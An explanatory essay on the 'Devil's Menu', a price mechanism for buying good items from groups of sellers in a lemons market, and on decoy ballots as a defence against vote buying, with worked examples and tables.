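In general, V is the reservation price for a good item (here $1,000) and ε is a very small amount (here $1). The four prices are V + ε and ε for a "high" claim, and θ and 2ε for a "low" one. Only θ, here $402, takes some working out.

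As under the simple mechanism, owners can refuse to sell at the end, but the buyer must buy from everyone who accepts. She must also follow her selection rule. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that she could bind herself with a smart contract, a program that runs on a public ledger and makes the payments automatically. Owners could then send in their claims at any time before a deadline.

If everyone is honest, each town has ten "high" claims and a score of 1. Each false claim adds 0.1. Suppose the five towns make 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 false claims. The buyer selects the honest town and randomly picks one of the three towns tied at 1.1. The town with a score of 1.3 has no chance of being selected. In the version of the paper published in 2022, Gersbach and colleagues identify the common feature of all their variants as the buyer's ability to neglect the groups with the most false claims.

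Dividing by the number of good cars allows for towns of different sizes. Subtracting the number of good cars from the number of "high" claims would work too.

### Why honesty is the only equilibrium

As under the simple mechanism, the owners of good cars do best to say "high", so no town's score can be below 1.

The owner of a bad car would lie if his claim had no effect on his town's chance of being selected, because "high" pays $599 more than "low" in a selected town and only $1 less in any other. But a false claim raises his town's score, which may keep the town from being selected.

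The main theorem says that honesty is the only equilibrium if θ is at least

(q/k) × V + 2ε,

where k is the number of groups and q is the number the buyer selects. With two towns out of five, this comes to 2/5 × $1,000 + $2 = $402. The theorem assumes that no owner makes a claim that could never leave him better off than the alternative, and its proof considers only owners who settle on one claim instead of choosing at random.

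The proof rules out every pattern of claims except honesty. First, a town whose score is too high for it to be selected must contain at least one liar, since an honest town scores 1, the lowest possible score. The liar gets $1, but he would get at least $2 if he said "low", and more if the change got his town selected. So an equilibrium cannot include a town that has no chance of being selected.

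The remaining towns must therefore either be selected outright or tie for the last places. Suppose all five tie with one false claim each. Each liar has a 2/5 chance of $1,001 and a 3/5 chance of $1, which is worth $401 on average. If he withdraws his claim, his town's score drops below the others, the buyer selects it for certain, and he gets $402, a dollar more than by lying. This pattern therefore cannot last either. The same holds for any larger number of false claims in a tie. If one town has already been selected outright, the other four compete for a single place, and a liar's chance falls to 1/4.

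That leaves only the pattern in which every town scores 1. The owner of a bad car who says "low" then has a 2/5 chance of receiving $402 and a 3/5 chance of receiving $2, for an average of $162. If he lies, his town is the only one with a false claim, so it loses and he gets $1.

Almost all of the $402 is needed to break ties between towns full of liars. Once everyone else is honest, $2 is enough to keep the last owner honest too.

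### What the buyer needs

If the owner of one bad car says "high" by mistake, his town drops out and the buyer picks two of the other four. She still gets 20 good cars and spends no more than before. She can cope with false claims in three towns, as long as the other two are honest.

She needs more money than she expects to spend, because owners have to believe she could pay even if everyone in the selected towns said "high", which would cost her about $80,000. Gersbach and colleagues show that this amount is enough to run the menu, provided everyone knows she has it.

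The share of good cars doesn't affect the price θ. If each town had one good car and 39 bad ones, $402 would still keep the owners honest. But the buyer would have to pay about $400 for each of the 39 bad cars, so each good car would cost her about $16,600 in all.

The owners also don't have to make their claims at the same time. If the owners before them answered honestly, the next owner does best by answering honestly too. If the buyer wants only 15 good cars, she can pick 15 at random from the 20 owners who say "high" in the selected towns. This cuts a liar's chance of being paid by a quarter, so a "low" price of about $300 is enough.

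The model has only two kinds of item, but Gersbach and colleagues say the menu can be extended by adding two prices for each further quality. A harder problem is that owners of equally good cars may want different prices. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* considers this problem for ballots. The buyer can set V at the highest reservation price and overpay nearly everyone, or set it lower and lose the sellers who want more.

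### Buying from one town at a time

The buyer can reduce θ by running the menu twice and buying the good cars of only one town each time. In the second round, four towns compete for one place. A liar in a four-way tie has a 1/4 chance of $1,001, so $252 is enough to make him withdraw. The general condition is that θ be at least

V/(k − q + 1) + 2ε,

where q is now the number of rounds.

Gersbach and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last round, and note that a lower price would be enough in earlier rounds, when more towns compete. With five towns in the first round, the required price would be $202 if owners in losing towns had to accept the token payment. If an owner can refuse it and try again, his second chance is worth about $65, which makes him more willing to gamble in the first round. A liar in a five-way tie then expects almost $252, so the buyer has to offer the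 same price in both rounds.

This approach works much better with smaller groups. Suppose the 200 owners live on 50 streets, each with one good car and three bad ones. If the buyer selects 20 streets at once, θ is still $402, because 20/50 equals 2/5. If she selects them one at a time, 31 streets are still competing in the last round, and θ falls to about $34. But she has to know that every street has exactly one good car, and she needs 20 rounds.

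### Token payments

The strong form of the Devil's Menu cuts the price of a bad car to almost nothing. The simplest way to do this is to pay $2 for every "low" claim, whether or not the town is selected.

Honesty is still an equilibrium, because if everyone else is honest, the owner of a bad car gets $2 for telling the truth and $1 for lying. But it is no longer the only one. Suppose that all 30 owners of bad cars in every town say "high". The towns tie with a score of 4, and each owner has a 2/5 chance of $1,001. If one of them switches to "low", his town wins for certain, but he gets only $2 while his neighbours collect $1,001 each, so he is much better off continuing to lie.

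There is an equilibrium in which every town has the same number of liars, for any number from 0 to 30. With one liar per town, the liar expects $401 and would get $2 by withdrawing. An honest neighbour gets $2 and would get $1 by joining him, because a second false claim would leave the town with no chance of winning. Across these equilibria, the buyer pays between about $20,000 and about $80,000. At the top of that range, she does no better than if she had bought every car in two towns at the full price.

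### Six prices

To get rid of these other equilibria, Gersbach and colleagues distinguish between towns with scores below the cutoff, which the buyer selects outright, and towns that tie at the cutoff and win the draw.

| Owner's claim | Town selected outright | Town selected by lot | Town not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | $1,001 | $1,001 | $1 |
| "Low" | $999 | $2 | $2 |

A liar in a five-way tie still expects $401. If he withdraws his claim, his town wins outright and he gets $999. So ties between liars break up, as they do under the basic menu, but a liar now gains $598 by withdrawing instead of $1.

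When everyone is honest, all five towns tie at 1 and the buyer picks two at random. No town wins outright, so nobody collects the $999. The owners of bad cars get $2 each, and any one of them who lied would get $1. The theorem for this version is again that honesty is the only equilibrium, given the same restriction on how owners choose.

The buyer no longer pays to break up ties, but the owner of a bad car now gets only a dollar more by being honest than by lying, compared with $161 more under the basic menu. The rules are also harder to defend to sellers, because owners who said "low" can get $999 in one selected town and $2 in another. Gersbach and colleagues admit that sellers may not accept this as readily, although a smart contract could carry it out.

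A buyer with no use for bad cars can avoid most of them by promising to buy each one with only a small probability. She cannot refuse them altogether, because honest owners of bad cars must expect to gain at least a little more than liars in losing towns.

### What the menu costs and what it earns

Gersbach and colleagues compare their menus by how much the buyer spends. The profits in the next table follow from the values in the five towns, where a good car is worth $1,300 to the buyer and a bad one $200, and are not taken from their work. The table leaves out the payments of a dollar or two. The buyer gets all 150 bad cars in every row, plus 20 good cars in every row but the top one.

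| Scheme | Price of a bad car in the selected towns | Total spent | Spent per good car | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only bad cars | – | Almost $0 | – | $30,000 |
| Buy every car in two towns at $1,000 | $1,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 | −$24,000 |
| Basic menu | $400 | $44,000 | $2,200 | $12,000 |
| Basic menu, one town at a time | $250 | $35,000 | $1,750 | $21,000 |
| Strong form | Almost $0 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $36,000 |

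The basic menu nearly halves the cost of getting 20 good cars, but a buyer who cares only about profit would make $18,000 more by not buying them. She gains $300 on each good car but must pay $1,200 in rents to the owners of three bad ones. Buying from one town at a time reduces those rents to $750, which is still more than her gain. Only the strong form is more profitable than offering a dollar for any car.

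The basic menu can be profitable on a small scale. If the buyer wants a share f of the 50 good cars, she gains $300 on each of 50f cars and pays $1,000f for each of 150f bad ones. Her profit changes by

15,000f − 150,000f².

Rents grow with the square of f, because when she buys from more towns, she pays more owners and pays each of them more. She breaks even when f is 10 percent and does best at 5 percent, where she gains $375. With only five towns, the smallest share she can get by selecting whole towns is 20 percent, where she loses $3,000.

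Gersbach and colleagues model a buyer who values her target number of good items so highly that she puts getting them ahead of saving money, and to whom bad items are worth nothing. One example would be a taxi firm that cannot open without 20 reliable cars. The firm would prefer the basic menu to having no good cars if each good car was worth at least $2,200 to it, but buying every car in two towns would make sense only if each was worth at least $4,000. The usual buyer in a lemons market, who values a good car at somewhat more than its owner does, gains nothing from the basic menu in the five towns.

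### Market makers and regulators

A buyer whose menu works learns the quality of every car she buys. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that she could become a market maker, a dealer who buys to resell, and charge different prices for good and bad cars. Ordinary buyers could then shop without worrying about lemons.

They would first have to believe her. She could run the menu on a public ledger, so everyone could see what each owner said about his car. A town with a false claim normally loses, so a "high" claim from a selected town would be good evidence of quality.

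Alternatively, buyers may know only how many good and bad cars the dealer bought. If she has 20 of each and offers them in two lots of 20 at different prices, she gains nothing by moving a bad car into the expensive lot, because a good car would have to go into the cheap one. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that her labels would be credible. But she also loses nothing by mislabelling cars this way, so a dealer who wanted to do a friend a favour could sell him a good car at the low price.

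A profit-seeking dealer would face the same figures as the buyer in the table, so she would use only the strong form. Gersbach and colleagues also consider a government agency with a large budget, which might care more about getting good cars traded. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* gives one reason for this aim: trade sometimes benefits people other than the buyer and the seller, so more of it can be worthwhile even if some sales lose money.

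Suppose the agency can resell at $1,300 and $200 and only has to break even. With the best menu that ignores the towns' totals, it gets about 11 good cars. With the basic Devil's Menu, it gets 20 and has $12,000 left over. If it buys from one town at a time, it can afford to buy from three, which gets it 30 good cars and leaves $9,000. So the basic menu suits a public body much better than a dealer, because the rents that make it unprofitable for a dealer are, for a public body, only transfers to the owners of bad cars.

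Even the strong form cannot get the agency all 50 good cars. The menu works by making towns compete, so at least one town has to lose, and its ten good cars stay unsold. If the agency tried to select all five towns, the required θ would rise to the full $1,000 and the menu would save no money.

Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the purchases might revive the rest of the market by changing the mix of what is left. In the five towns, once the agency has bought all 150 bad cars, every car still in private hands is good, and ordinary buyers would pay more than $1,000 for one. But the owner of a bad car in a losing town can predict this, and he will not sell for $2 if he can pass his car off as a good one next week. Any agency that wanted to revive the private market would have to stop him, for example by publishing what each owner had said.

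The agency also needs to know how many good cars each town has, and it cannot work this out from the claims. If it took the number of "high" claims as the number of good cars, every town would score exactly 1 however many owners lied. More generally, Vaccari (2026) proves in *Market tallies* that no procedure that relies only on what participants report can accept the truth in every situation and also reject every report that conflicts with the true totals. The totals have to come from another source, such as a registry, an audit or a platform's own records.

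Such records may be easier to get for groups than for individuals. Gersbach and colleagues point out that companies with customer data often aren't allowed to sell information about a particular person but can sell figures for a group. A chain of garages might be allowed to reveal that ten of the 40 cars in a town are sound without saying which ten.

Vaccari finds that a check on honesty can require very little public information. With 50 good cars, a registry could announce only that the number is even. If everyone else is honest, a single false claim makes the number of "high" claims odd, and the market organiser cancels all trade. With more than two qualities, the registry needs only as many possible announcements as there are qualities or buyer types, whichever is greater, however many people take part. But as with the simple mechanism, one mistake stops all trade. Two false claims also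 cancel out and go unnoticed. The Devil's Menu needs more detailed figures because it has to compare towns, but it allows trade to continue with the honest ones.

Vaccari also treats keeping sellers honest and organising the sales as separate problems. Even if everyone knows which cars are good, several buyers may go after the same one while another equally good car attracts nobody. Vaccari proposes an organiser who sets the prices and the number of places in each part of the market, then assigns the buyers. A market maker who already owns the cars could do the same job by selling each one once.

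## Whether the Devil's Menu survives large groups, errors and collusion

The buyer in the five towns has to know that each town has exactly ten good cars, and the owners have to believe that she will run the menu only once. Gersbach and colleagues relax both assumptions for the basic four-price menu, and also consider a seller who wants the purchase to fail. They find that honesty survives in each case, but their proofs do not cover every way the menu could fail. The calculations below for the five towns and other small examples are not from their work.

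### Unknown counts, second rounds and saboteurs

Suppose hail has ruined the same number of good cars in every town, and the buyer doesn't know how many. She can subtract the number of good cars she expected before the hail from each town's "high" claims, but she can no longer divide the claims by the actual number. If she expected 12 good cars in one town and 8 in another, and the hail ruined 4 in each, honest owners make 8 and 4 "high" claims. Both totals are 4 below what she expected, so the towns tie, as they should. Dividing by the expected numbers would give scores of 0.67 and 0.5, favouring the smaller town.

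Gersbach and colleagues prove that a price of $402 for bad cars is still enough to make honesty the only equilibrium in which no owner would want to change his claim even after learning the quality of every other car. This holds even if the owners disagree about how bad the hail was. The proof requires the damage to be equal in every town, but Gersbach and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely.

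The Devil's Menu can also include a second round in case the first fails. One patient owner of a bad car could force a second round under the simple mechanism, but not under the Devil's Menu, because the buyer ignores that owner's town and buys from the others. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium however patient the owners are.

Impatience matters only for ruling out other equilibria. The proof allows one owner not to mind waiting at all, but everyone else must value a dollar in the second round at less than

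k / (q(k − 1 + q))

dollars today, where k is the number of groups and q the number the buyer selects. For two towns out of five this is about 42 cents. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the rounds would have to be 18 years apart. Gersbach and colleagues say that the limit could be looser, and the steps of their proof in fact support k/(q(k − q + 1)), which is 62.5 cents, or a gap of about ten years. If the buyer wants only one town, both formulas give a full dollar, so any impatience is enough.

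A saboteur's false claim removes only his own town from the competition. According to Gersbach and colleagues, the menu still works with saboteurs in up to k − q − 1 groups, or two of the five towns, which leaves three towns competing for two places. But losing a town weakens the competition. Suppose two owners of bad cars in one town say "high" whatever happens, and each of the other four towns has one liar. Those four towns tie for two places, so each liar has an even chance of $1,001, which is worth $501 on average. He would get only $402 by withdrawing his claim, so the buyer would have to pay $502 for a bad car to break the tie.

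### Collusion within and between towns

If the owners of bad cars in one town agree to lie, the buyer shops elsewhere. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that collusion hurts her only if it spans enough groups. Here it would have to include at least four of the five towns.

If all 150 owners of bad cars form a ring and say "high", each expects $401 instead of $162, and the buyer pays about $80,000 instead of $44,000. A member who left the ring would get $402, only a dollar more, so the members would not need to trust each other very much. If the buyer paid $502 for bad cars, a member would gain $101 by leaving, but this would add $6,000 to the cost of an honest purchase.

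The conclusion about single towns covers only agreements among owners of bad cars. If one of a town's ten owners of good cars says "low", he gives up a 40 percent chance of making a dollar. But his town's score falls to 0.9, so the buyer is certain to select it, and the 30 owners of bad cars get $402 each instead of an average of $162. Together they gain $7,200 on average and could easily share some of it with him.

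They don't need to know who owns a good car. They could promise $100 to anyone who says "low" and then turns down the buyer's $402, since no owner of a bad car would give up $402 for $100. The buyer would lose one good car in that town. If the other towns copied the idea, they would all compete to hide their good cars from her.

### Owners who choose at random

The proof that honesty is the only equilibrium relies on a liar in a tied town knowing that he can ensure the town is selected by withdrawing. If the other owners choose at random, a case the theorem doesn't cover, he can't know whether there will be a tie.

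Suppose a buyer wants the good car from one of two streets, each with one good car and ten bad ones. A good car is worth $1,000 to its owner, so the theorem requires a price of about $500 for a bad one. All but one of the owners of bad cars toss a coin to decide whether to lie. The buyer then chooses the remaining owner's street 59 percent of the time if that owner is honest and 41 percent of the time if he lies. Ignoring the token payments, the owner earns about $294 on average by being honest and about $412 by lying.

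Tossing coins is not an equilibrium, because everyone would rather lie. There are two equilibria in which all 20 owners of bad cars lie with the same probability. With token payments of $1 and $2, that probability is about 12 percent in one and 99.95 percent in the other. Between the two, lying pays better than honesty, so if the owners expect a little more than 12 percent of the others to lie, each has a reason to lie more often, until almost everyone does. The buyer then pays about $11,000 for one good car, the same as if she had bought every car in the street at the full price.

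The buyer could rule out both of these equilibria by raising the price of a bad car to about $710, but her saving would then fall from half of the full-price bill to less than a third. In the five towns, if everyone else with a bad car tosses a coin to decide whether to lie, a seller with a bad car earns about $340 by lying and about $185 by telling the truth.

Honesty is still an equilibrium in all these cases, but the buyer cannot count on the owners ending up in it. In the summary of their 2022 version, Gersbach and colleagues mention only equilibria without false claims, and that weaker statement holds.

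### When a single claim stops mattering

Gersbach and colleagues say that the menu also works for a continuum of sellers, a population so large that each seller is an infinitely small part of it. The buyer could even divide them into groups at random, because by the law of large numbers every group would have the same share of good cars.

But in a group of that size, no single claim affects the score. If a town has a 40 percent chance of selection, an owner of a bad car expects $401 from lying and $162 from honesty, so he lies, as does everyone else with a bad car. No town can stay honest, because the buyer would select an honest town for its low score, and its owners would then have a reason to lie. In the only equilibrium, everyone says "high". Gersbach and colleagues claim only that no sizeable share of the owners would depart from honesty, but each owner gains by departing alone.

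In a finite city with 30,000 honest owners of bad cars, one false claim is still enough for the city to lose its place. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, show that finite populations and a continuum can have radically different equilibria, with examples that include corporate takeovers. They find that the difference disappears if people's actions are observed with some noise and the total amount of noise doesn't shrink too quickly as the population grows.

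The noise here would come from ordinary mistakes. The next table shows what one more owner of a bad car can expect if 1 percent of the owners of bad cars in all five towns say "high" by accident and everyone else is honest.

| Bad cars in each town | Accidental claims per town, on average | Chance that a liar's town is selected | Average payment for lying | Average payment for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
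| 30 | 0.3 | 1% | $14 | $164 |
| 200 | 2 | 18% | $180 | $163 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 38% | $382 | $162 |

In a small town, accidental claims are rare enough that a deliberate lie almost always makes the town lose its place. Lying is already slightly more profitable than honesty when each town has 200 bad cars, and with 30,000, one extra claim makes little difference among hundreds of accidental ones.

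Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, makes the condition more precise. In one example, a corporate raider offers to buy a company's shares only if every shareholder sells. This makes each shareholder's answer decisive, which Segal considers implausible when there are many shareholders. Segal then supposes that each answer has a small chance of getting lost in the mail. As the number of shareholders grows, their behavior approaches that of people whose own answers make no difference, provided the expected number of lost answers grows without bound. This holds even if the chance of losing any one answer falls to zero. So for the Devil's Menu, the number of accidental claims in a town matters more than the error rate.

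*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) reaches a similar conclusion for one large player who faces many small ones and can tell them apart, a position close to the buyer's. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama) extends the idea to populations where new people keep replacing old ones. In a population of any size, newcomers who can see exactly what everyone else is doing may all contribute to a public good, because a single free rider would end the cooperation. But if they see only a noisy signal, each acts almost as though he had no influence on the others.

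The menu therefore works better on a single street than across a whole city, provided the buyer can find out exactly how many good cars each street has.

### A gap in the six-price menu

The $999 in the six-price menu goes only to towns below the cutoff, which is the score of the last town to win a place. If the buyer wants only one town, the cutoff is the lowest score, so no town is below it and she never pays the $999. The menu is then the same as the version with token payments, in which the owners may all keep saying "high". If they do, she pays about $40,000 for ten good cars.

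Something similar can happen when she wants two towns. Suppose one town is honest and each of the other four has one liar. The honest town is below the cutoff, so its 30 owners of bad cars get $999 each. The other four towns tie for the second spot, and each liar expects $251. If one of them withdraws his claim, his town ties with the honest one and the buyer selects both. Neither town is then below the cutoff, so he gets $2. No owner gains by changing his claim, and the buyer spends about $51,000 instead of $20,000.

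Both examples contradict the theorem that honesty is the only equilibrium under six prices. Gersbach and colleagues mention in a footnote that a group can be certain to be selected and still get the lower price, but their proof assumes that a liar who withdraws always gets the higher price.

The buyer can fix this by paying $999 in every town that she selects without drawing lots. A liar in a tie then always gains by withdrawing. When everyone is honest, the towns tie, so the new rule costs her nothing. With this rule, the theorem holds for owners who don't choose at random.

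### When the buyer miscounts

According to *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots*, a buyer who doesn't know exactly how many good items each group has can use the expected numbers, but she may pay the high price for some worthless items. In the five towns, the result depends on whether her estimate is too high or too low. If a town has 11 good cars and she thinks it has ten, its honest score is 1.1 and she buys elsewhere.

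If the town has only eight good cars, its score is 0.8 when every owner is honest. One owner of a bad car can lie safely, because a score of 0.9 is still the lowest. A second false claim would make the town's score equal to the others, so under the basic menu only one owner lies. The buyer gets eight good cars instead of ten and pays $1,001 for a bad one. She will also select this town every time, because the towns whose good cars she has overcounted have the lowest scores.

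Honesty can break down altogether if the number of good cars varies independently from town to town. Suppose each of the 40 cars in a town is good with probability 1/4, and neither the buyer nor the owners know the totals. The average is still ten, but a town could easily have two or three more or fewer. Even if everyone else is honest, an owner of a bad car expects about $310 from lying and $175 from honesty, because one more claim often doesn't change which towns win. The buyer would have to pay more than $700 for a bad car to keep its owner honest. Even then, she would get only 15 or 16 good cars on average from the two selected towns, because the towns with the fewest good cars make the fewest claims.

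Larger random groups don't solve the problem. In a town of 40,000 cars, the buyer would know that the share of good ones was very close to a quarter, but their number would typically differ from 10,000 by about 87, and luck would still decide the ranking.

Under the six-price menu, an error of a single car can cost the buyer most of her profit. If a town has nine good cars instead of ten, its honest score of 0.9 is below the cutoff, and its 31 owners of bad cars get $999 each. The buyer's profit falls from about $36,000 to about $5,000, although she could have made $30,000 by buying only bad cars. The same thing happens if the town does have ten good cars but one of their owners says "low", by mistake or for a bribe. Paying $999 whenever she selects a town without a draw doesn't prevent this.

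### When owners want different prices

So far every good car has been worth $1,000 to its owner. Suppose instead that the ten owners of good cars in each town want $600, $700 and so on up to $1,500. To get all 20 good cars in two towns, the buyer has to offer just over $1,500, which raises the price of a bad car to $602. She spends about $66,000, or $3,300 for each good car.

If she keeps the price of a good car at $1,001, only five owners in each town will sell. She gets ten good cars for about $34,000, or $3,400 each. The lower price doesn't make good cars cheaper here, because she still pays $402 for each of the 60 bad cars and gets half as many good ones.

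*Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* predicts that sellers who want more than the top price will stay out. But an owner who wants $1,500 would refuse every price on this menu, so he has nothing to lose by saying "high". A few such claims can keep a town from being selected unless the buyer has allowed for them.

Owners may also value their bad cars differently. Someone who values his at $300 gains only $102 by selling it for $402. If five towns tie with one liar each, his false claim gives him a 40 percent chance of gaining $701, or about $280 on average, so he won't withdraw it. The buyer would have to raise the price to $581 to change his mind, and she would have to pay that for every bad car in the selected towns, including those worth nothing to their owners.

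## Decoy ballots: votes that are worthless on purpose

Election organisers can create a lemons problem for vote buyers by deliberately adding worthless ballots, whereas the bad cars in a used-car market are there by accident. These decoy ballots look and work like real ones, but the organisers do not count them. A vote buyer cannot tell the two apart, and anyone holding a decoy has a strong reason to sell it.

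### A thousand voters in place of millions

In *Random-Sample Voting*, the cryptographer David Chaum (2022) proposes letting a small random sample of voters decide each question for the whole electorate. If 576 of 1,000 randomly drawn voters vote YES, the odds of that happening without a YES majority in the population are below one in a million. Each voter takes part rarely and can study a single question properly.

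A small sample is also cheap to corrupt. If 55 percent of a sample of 1,000 would vote NO, a buyer can change the result by getting 51 NO voters to switch. In a full vote among 40 million people with the same split, she would need about two million to switch.

Voting from home makes a vote easier to sell, because nobody stops the voter from showing the buyer how he votes. In Chaum's system, a ballot arrives by post with a serial number and two codes, one for YES and one for NO. The voter enters one code on a public website, where anyone can see the code but not which answer it stands for. A seller can show the buyer his printed ballot and let her check that the right code appears on the website.

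Chaum's scheme lets any eligible voter request a decoy ballot. The election authority mails decoys mixed in with the real ballots and accepts their codes in the same way. It also sends the requester a separate proof-of-decoy, so that only he can be sure what he has. He then finds a buyer, usually one on the other side of the question, and sells her the decoy. The public audit after the vote shows that the authority didn't count the decoys, but it doesn't reveal which ballots they were.

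The authority is supposed to watch the market and issue enough decoys to keep the price below what would tempt a real voter. Suppose a real ballot is worth $1,300 to the buyer and a quarter of the ballots on offer are real. She will pay at most $325 for any ballot, so a voter who wants $1,000 for his real one keeps it. As in Akerlof's market, only the worthless goods are then left for sale.

Chaum reports that the Council of Europe used the system, decoys included, in a binding election.

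### Four kinds of seller

Parkes, Tylkin and Xia (2017), in *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots*, built the first game-theoretic model of how many decoys are needed and who should get them. Their buyer wants YES to win an election that NO would otherwise be expected to win. She offers the same price to everyone she approaches and has a fixed budget, measured in the number of ballots it will buy. Money left over is worth nothing to her. She knows who has a ballot but not whose is real. This is a harder test for decoys than Chaum's assumption that buyers will have trouble finding the voters at all.

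The holders fall into four groups, from the highest reservation price to the lowest:

1. people with a real ballot who would vote NO,
2. people with a real ballot who would vote YES,
3. people with a decoy who favour YES,
4. people with a decoy who favour NO.

Selling a real ballot carries a risk of being caught, and a NO voter also dislikes voting YES. Someone selling a decoy risks little, and if he favours NO, he even enjoys wasting the buyer's money. The buyer wants only real ballots, but any price high enough to get them will also attract everyone with a decoy.

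The proof-of-decoy matters because selling votes is normally shameful or illegal. A decoy seller who meets an angry neighbour can use it to show that he was helping to protect the election. There must be no proof that a ballot is real, or the buyer would insist on seeing it.

### Where to put the decoys

Everyone in this model can observe something about each voter, such as his neighbourhood, that indicates how likely he is to vote YES. The buyer works out what share of the ballots in each group are real NO ballots, and buys first from the group with the highest share.

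The authority should therefore put its decoys in whichever group the buyer would go to first, until that group is no better for her than the next. Suppose three neighbourhoods have 300 real ballots each, and the authority has 225 decoys to give out.

| Neighbourhood | Real ballots that would go to NO | Share without decoys | Decoys | Share with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 270 | 90% | 150 | 60% |
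| Centre | 225 | 75% | 75 | 60% |
| South | 90 | 30% | 0 | 30% |

The first 60 decoys go to North, which brings it down to 75 percent, level with Centre. The rest go to North and Centre in proportions that keep them level. South gets none, because the buyer wasn't going there.

NO leads by 585 votes to 315, so the buyer has to turn 135 votes to force a tie. That takes about 150 purchases in North without decoys and 225 with the decoys in the table. If the authority had instead given each neighbourhood 75 decoys, 72 percent of purchases in North would still turn a vote, and she would need about 188.

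Parkes and colleagues prove that this levelling is the best the authority can do for any given number of decoys. In their version the chance of voting YES, θ, varies continuously from 0 to 1. Write f(θ) for the density of voters at θ and F(θ) for the share at or below it. With r real ballots and d decoys, the best density of decoys is

(r/d) × (x − θ) f(θ) / (1 − x)

for voters with θ below a cutoff x, and zero above it. The cutoff solves

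(area under F from 0 to x) / (1 − x) = d/r.

Below the cutoff, every ballot the buyer gets has the same chance, 1 − x, of being a real NO vote. The firmest NO voters receive the most decoys relative to their numbers.

Parkes and colleagues simulate a population in which the average voter has a one-in-three chance of voting YES. In one set of simulations, they keep 750 real ballots and add decoys, and find that even a fairly small number of decoys helps. The table below applies their formulas to that case and shows how many ballots a buyer can purchase before her chance of changing the result reaches 1 percent.

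| Decoys added to 750 real ballots | Safe budget, decoys spread evenly | Safe budget, best distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 106 |
| 100 | 120 | 150 |
| 250 | 141 | 186 |
| 500 | 176 | 238 |

The best distribution gets more protection from 100 decoys than an even spread gets from 250.

### When decoys replace real ballots

The other set of simulations fixes the total at 1,000 ballots, so each decoy replaces a real vote. Spreading the decoys evenly can then be useless. If the authority turns a fifth of the 900 ballots in the three-neighbourhood example into decoys, spread evenly, the buyer's purchases in North work only 72 percent of the time instead of 90. But there are also a fifth fewer real votes, so she has to turn 108 instead of 135. She still needs 150 purchases, because 108 divided by 0.72 is 150. The decoys only shrink the sample, which makes the result depend more on luck.

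Luck helps whichever side is behind. If the buyer's budget is too small to change the expected result, the authority wants as little luck as possible, and Parkes and colleagues prove that an evenly spreading authority should then issue no decoys. If her budget is large enough, the authority wants as much luck as possible, and should issue a single real ballot among 999 decoys and hope that she misses it. Parkes and colleagues say that this is not a good use of decoys.

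Targeted decoys still help when the total is fixed. With the same 180 decoys, 120 in North and 60 in Centre, the buyer needs 180 purchases instead of 150. Parkes and colleagues report that the optimal defence withstands around twice the buyer's budget that real ballots alone could. The gain depends on the risk the authority will accept. At a 1 percent risk, their formula gives a safe budget of about 147 ballots without decoys and about 186, or about a quarter more, with the best mix of roughly 740 real ballots and 260 decoys. The formula gives a doubling only when the buyer is already more likely than not to succeed, and the best defence then leaves hardly any real ballots.

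I would be a strange economy, though, to hold the total fixed.

A real ballot takes more work than a decoy, because its holder has to study the question, while a decoy holder only has to find a buyer. If all 750 real ballots are kept, adding about 370 well-placed decoys doubles the safe budget, even at a 1 percent risk.

### Who chooses the decoy holders

An authority that sends decoys mainly to NO voters may look as if it is taking sides. It also has to guess which side the buyer is on. Parkes and colleagues do not settle how to protect equally against buyers on both sides, but they suggest two ways to let the public decide who gets decoys.

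In the first defence, called the civic duty defence, people ask for a decoy and the authority picks among them at random. If firmer NO voters are proportionately more likely to ask, the requests follow the same pattern as the best distribution, and the right number of decoys will match it exactly. In the simulations, this defence does almost as well as the best distribution. The second defence is an auction. It sends decoys to everyone below some cutoff in proportion to their numbers, so too few go to the firmest NO voters. It does worse than the civic duty defence but better than no decoys.

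Decoy ballots are harder to place when there is a third option on the ballot. In *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots Extended Version*, Parkes and colleagues give an example with 1,000 voters who each have a 25 percent chance of choosing X and a 75 percent chance of choosing Z, and 600 who are certain to choose Y. A buyer who wants X to win can afford 450 ballots. If she buys them all from the first group, Y beats X by 600 votes to about 588. If she buys them all from the second, Z beats X by 750 to 700. But if she buys 343 from the first and 107 from the second, X wins with about 614 votes against 493 for each rival. The group she wants to buy from next changes as she buys, so the authority cannot simply place its decoys in the group that looks best to her at the start.

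### A buyer with several prices

These results all depend on the buyer offering a single price. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* drops that assumption and treats a real ballot as a good car and a decoy as a bad one. If each of five districts has 10 real ballots and 30 decoys, the buyer can use the same menu of prices as in the five towns to make decoy holders reveal that their ballots are decoys.

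A buyer who offers a menu pays people who say "low", so she can ask them for their proof-of-decoy. Parkes and colleagues remark that nobody would show a buyer this proof because she would then refuse to deal with him, which is true when she offers one price. Asking for the proof would also stop a district from improving its score by having someone with a real ballot say "low". A proof that convinced only its holder would be useless to the buyer, but the holder could no longer use it to clear his name.

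The single-price and menu schemes assume that the buyer has similar knowledge. In Parkes and colleagues' model, she knows how many decoys there are and how the authority spread them across the population. With one price, she can use this only to decide where to buy votes. To offer a menu, she must know more exactly how many real ballots each district has, or at least how the districts compare. The menu also works only if people believe her promises and decoy holders care only about money.

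The last of these is doubtful, because Chaum's decoy holders volunteered to waste the buyer's money. If one in ten of them says "high" whatever he is paid, each district will have about three false claims, with some variation by chance. At the prices that worked for the five towns, another decoy holder can then expect about $226 from lying and $170 from honesty, so those who want the money start lying too. The menu still works when a couple of districts contain saboteurs, but the civic duty defence would put some in every district.

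### Hiding the numbers

The simplest defence against sorting is to keep the district figures from the buyer. Chaum notes that a random-sample election need not report results by locality, and that the authority can hide the number of ballots until the polls close. In the basic version of his audit, anyone can later see who was sent a ballot, but not which of those ballots were real.

Hiding only the national total would not be enough, because the buyer described by Gersbach and colleagues needs to know only the relative numbers. A buyer who knew that every district had an equal share could still compare districts, so the shares must also be uncertain.

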